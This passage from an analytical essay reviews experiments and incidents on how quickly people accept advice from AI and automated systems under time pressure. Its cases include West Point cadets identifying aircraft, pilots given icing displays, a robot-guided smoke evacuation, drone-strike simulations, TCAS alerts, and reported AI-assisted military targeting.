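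Researchers would present some problems without advice in both windows. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) offers a natural way to do this. Its participants had ten or seven seconds to identify an aircraft, and in some scenarios they learned that their team could not reach them with a recommendation. To estimate how often people would match the advice without seeing it, researchers could compare each unaided answer with the advice the adviser would have given. They would need a separate match rate for each score, even with difficulty balanced, because higher-scored advice is right more often. On yes-or-no problems, a person who is right 70% of the time alone would match 52% of advice scored 55% and 68% of advice scored 95%.

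To record whether players check the advice, the game could hide the radar and the recommendation behind separate boxes, as Teoh and Hutcherson did with sums of money. If a player opens the recommendation, never opens the radar and sends the recommended number of aircraft, that is good evidence that they accepted the advice without checking it. If they open the radar, they may have evaluated the advice or only glanced at the screen. Having to open a box might discourage checking, so some participants should play with everything visible to show whether the boxes change how often players match the advice.

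With 20 recommendations at each of five scores and 40 unaided problems, a participant in the experiment would make 140 decisions under each time limit. These would take up to 70 minutes with the 30-second limit and up to four hours and 40 minutes with the two-minute limit, so the longer version would need several sessions.

*The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* recommends practice and a small bonus for answering in time, after an experiment in which only 26% of hurried participants met the limit. Both would reduce missed deadlines. The game should record each time-out as a separate outcome, whatever default action follows, and keep any late answer. Researchers would then report the number of time-outs at every score in both windows and estimate each threshold twice, first counting all time-outs as rejections and then counting them all as acceptances. If a player's revealed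 threshold is well below the stated one under both counts, missed deadlines cannot explain the gap.

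## Trained operators and systems in use

Training does not seem to make people consistently more or less likely to follow AI advice. Pathologists under time pressure moved their estimates slightly closer to an AI's, dermatologists mostly kept their own diagnoses, and loan specialists gave the AI's score too little weight. None of them faced an emergency. Experiments with cadets and pilots are closer to the naval commander's situation, and some systems already in use give their operators only seconds to act.

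### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After practising on five aircraft with no time limit, they had ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten more, which had some features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation would be right, so it was right about half the time.

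Participants read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or that it was "still undergoing testing". The paper calls these the high-confidence and low-confidence conditions, but neither description estimated how likely the adviser was to be right about the aircraft on the screen. The experiment therefore cannot show how much confidence people needed in practice before they relied on the adviser. The tool displayed no confidence indicators of its own, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reported that cadets looked at them.

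When the AI gave wrong advice about the easier aircraft, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The paper suggests that military and AI training may explain the gap. But the cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft. The comparison group identified 52%, about what guessing would produce. Five practice aircraft are too few to measure skill well, so adjusting for practice scores removes only part of this difference in skill.

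The paper reports almost no difference in the opposite error, rejecting right advice. It counts 44.4% of cadets' decisions and 45.1% of the comparison group's as this error, and concludes that training did not make cadets more willing to accept good recommendations. These figures are unlikely to measure under-reliance. The cadets made 516 decisions, and the AI was right in about 258 of them. The paper counts 229 rejections of right advice. If the cadets had really disagreed with the AI all 229 times, their first answers would have been wrong in almost 90% of the decisions where the AI was right. The count almost certainly includes cadets who had already chosen the right answer and had no reason to switch when the AI agreed.

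Cadets responded more to the adviser's description than the comparison group did. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, while the comparison group switched 11.7% and 11.4% of the time. (The paper's summary tables give overall switch rates about twice as high, 14% for cadets and 23% for the comparison group.) The paper treats the cadets' response as evidence of better-calibrated trust. That response was sensible given what they had read, but the two kinds of adviser were equally unreliable, so the description could not help them choose when to switch.

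The cadets' stated attitudes were a poor guide to their behaviour. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, by 7 percentage points, whereas in the comparison group agreement led by 27 points. But cadets were more likely than the comparison group to find AI exciting and less likely to find it sinister, and they scored slightly higher on the full seven-item trust scale, at 0.61 against 0.59. The trust scores alone would suggest that cadets would follow the AI at least as often as the comparison group.

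The comparison group took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, and the researchers did not assign anyone to military training at random. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the paper, told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

### What the larger survey adds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used the same task in a survey of about 9,000 adults, and the comparison group came from that survey. In the full sample, describing an AI as well tested raised the switch rate by less than two percentage points. The description made little difference to people with below-average trust in AI, but those with more trust switched noticeably more often when they read it.

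People who were better at identifying aircraft, or at least believed they were, switched to the AI's answer less often. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong later switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. In the survey, each extra practice aircraft a person identified was associated with a fall of 1.1 percentage points in switching. Cadets identified an average of 1.25 more practice aircraft than the comparison group, which would explain only about 1.4 points of the nine-point gap in the tables between cadets (14%) and the comparison group (23%).

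But differences in practice scores were mostly luck. The scores varied only slightly more than they would have if everyone had guessed, with a standard deviation of 1.21 aircraft instead of 1.12. Correcting for this noise makes the estimated effect of skill about five times as large, enough to explain most of the nine points. The correction assumes that luck in practice had no effect of its own, which may be wrong, because participants saw their results and a lucky score could have made them more confident. Skill could therefore explain anything from a small part of the difference to most of it.

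Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on people's background in AI, which they measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted switch rate was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% for those with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The fall is less certain than the rise, because three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on the background scale, which runs from 0 to 1. A low switch rate also doesn't show good judgement by itself, because people who reject good and bad advice alike also switch rarely.

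### Pilots given advice about ice

Pilots in a flight simulator, like the naval commander, have to act while the situation keeps changing. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 commercial pilots fly 20 approaches each. In most of the approaches, ice formed on the wings or the tailplane. The two kinds of icing call for different responses, and the wrong response can make the aircraft stall. Nine pilots flew without help, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond.

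In *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) report that the information on the displays was right 70% of the time. The pilots' stall rate was 30% without help, 18% when the information was right and 89% when it was wrong.

Weighted for 70% reliability, the two stall rates with the aid average 39%, so the aid would have caused more stalls than it prevented. To break even, it would have had to be right about 83% of the time. This figure is rough because it assumes the same stall rates on every approach, and four of the 20 had no ice. Some pilots may have followed wrong information at once, while others may have lost time working out whether to believe it, but the stall rates don't distinguish between the two.

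Wrong information did the most damage on the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be safer in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A status display leaves the pilot to choose the response, which gives them another chance to notice that something is wrong. Bragg and colleagues suggest that a command may still be preferable when a pilot has to react immediately, for example to a stall. That fits the formula for unchecked acceptance, because the option to check is of little use when the pilot has no time to do it.

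Checking may be difficult even with more time. In a survey that Bragg and colleagues describe, 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said that looking for ice was their main way of detecting it. But pilots can't see the tailplane from the cockpit, and they see less of the aircraft at night. So a pilot might sincerely say they would check any advice about ice before acting on it, and then find that they couldn't.

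McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether showing pilots a decision aid's current confidence would help them use it. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence change during the flight. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. Unlike the cadets' trust scores, these pilots' estimates of the aid's accuracy improved along with their flying.

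The experiment can show that changing confidence information helped pilots in an urgent task. It did not compare the same pilots' decisions with more and less time, so it cannot show whether urgency lowered the confidence they required.

### Following a robot through smoke

An emergency can make people hurry even when nobody has set a deadline. In one experiment, volunteers followed a robot to a meeting room and later had to leave through artificial smoke while an alarm sounded (Robinette, Li and colleagues, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, 2016). A hidden researcher controlled the robot (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016). On the way to the meeting room, the robot led some volunteers into the wrong room and circled twice. When the volunteers opened the door after the alarm, the robot directed them to an exit at the back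 of the building, although they had come in through a doorway marked with exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. In further trials, experimenters told some volunteers that the robot had broken down, or made the robot point towards a dark room partly blocked by furniture. According to R&D World (2016), 37 of the 42 volunteers across all the trials followed the robot's directions, two waited beside it for more instructions, and three left by the marked exit. This means that 11 of the 16 people in the further trials followed it.

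The researchers had expected people to abandon a robot that had already made mistakes. People had not trusted such a robot in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of the alarm. But the experiment had no group that left the same building calmly, so it can't separate the effect of urgency from the effects of a physical robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. Some volunteers may also have assumed that a university would not lead them into danger.

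Following the robot may have been reasonable, because a real emergency guide might know that fire had blocked the usual exit, and the volunteers could not easily check. The dark room is better evidence of over-reliance, because they could see that it had no obvious way out.

In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner warns that laboratory results may not apply to real emergencies, when people are often tense, confused and less likely to consider how well a robot is performing. Results also vary between staged evacuations. In one by Boukas and colleagues, which Wagner cites, a robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees to follow its guidance.

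### Drone targets and random advice

High stakes can lead people to rely on bad advice even when they have no deadline. In two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played drone operators after a reminder that their mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said whether it had shown enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They had no time limit for these decisions.

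The robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment changed their identification 58% of the time, and the 423 in the second did so 67% of the time. Initial answers were right in 72% of rounds in the first experiment and 65% in the second. After the robot disagreed, 54% of final answers were right in the first experiment and 41% in the second. Participants also went against their first identification in more than 60% of these cases when deciding whether to fire.

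Participants' opinions of the robot were consistent with these decisions. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.9. Those who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely to follow it. Participants had little chance to correct these impressions, because nobody told them whether they had been right.

The participants' confidence ratings are harder to reconcile with a high confidence threshold. In the first experiment, participants had to decide whom to kill. Those who changed their identification to match the robot's rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average before the change and 48 after it.

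This would not necessarily conflict with asking for 90% confidence, because when people have to choose between two identifications, it makes sense to pick the likelier one even if they are unsure. The decision to fire the missile is a better test, since an unsure participant could always hold fire. There is some sign that participants wanted stronger grounds for killing, because they were less likely to change an identification from civilians to enemies than from enemies to civilians.

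The cadets' switch rate of 14% exaggerates how much harder they were to sway than these participants, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. With two possible answers and random advice, the adviser would have disagreed about half the time. The figures in the tables therefore imply that cadets switched in at most about 28% of disagreements, and the comparison group in about 46%. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the tasks. People could compare the visible features of the easier aircraft with a guide, whereas the drone operators could not look at the missing symbol again.

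### When a rule replaces the threshold

Airline pilots may have to follow an automated instruction before they can check it. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft and issues an instruction to climb or descend when it predicts a dangerous encounter. It is conventional automation that follows fixed rules. Pilots learn to respond to the first instruction within about five seconds and to follow it even if an air traffic controller contradicts it. They may depart from it if following it would endanger the aircraft.

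The designers of TCAS chose the conditions that trigger an instruction, and aviation authorities decided that crews should follow it. Pilots see no confidence score, and they have to follow an instruction to descend suddenly even if they would like to be 90% certain first. Loan specialists given a simple yes-or-no signal had more discretion, because they could still overrule the AI.

Both crews need to follow the same rule because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend. If either crew acts on its own judgement instead, the other's correct response can become dangerous. This happened over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002. TCAS told the crew of a Russian airliner to climb, but they followed a controller's instruction to descend. The crew of a cargo aircraft followed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided and 71 people died.

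Compliance with these alerts measures how well pilots follow a rule. A crew may respond in three seconds despite doubting the alert, or not respond because they have the other aircraft in sight or are obeying a controller. Compliance therefore doesn't show how confident an adviser would have to be before pilots chose to follow it.

Fatal errors in military air defence have involved both rejecting a system's output and relying on it. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. They say that operators routinely defaulted to the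 automated settings, as was established practice. As with TCAS, procedure partly explained what looked like each operator's own willingness to rely on the machine.

### Reports from military targeting

Armed forces now also use AI to recommend or help identify targets. Israel has used systems called Gospel and Lavender to generate recommendations in Gaza. Early reports alleged that people reviewing Lavender's suggestions had only seconds to decide on a strike. *What is Human in Judgment?* says this account was probably wrong, citing later reporting in the Washington Post. It says Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted.

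The two accounts could both be partly true, because a commander can accept a low confidence level while the people under them review targets quickly. But if commanders set the level, an officer who approved a target that scored just above it may have been following an order, and the officer's own threshold could have been higher or lower.

During the 2026 US-Israeli war on Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, but this rate doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target. Twenty teams working at the same time would have had almost half an hour per target, and staff may have prepared many of the targets beforehand.

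One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A human could make that decision after hours of checking or could simply approve whatever appears on the screen.

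To estimate an operator's threshold, researchers would need to know which recommendations the operator accepted and rejected, and the score shown for each. Reports about strikes leave out the rejected targets and rarely include what the operator saw. A disastrous strike might follow from a score of 60% that someone accepted too readily, or from a score of 99% based on an old photograph. Even if investigators confirmed that an operator had looked at a target for only ten seconds, they would not know what score that operator would have considered too low to accept.
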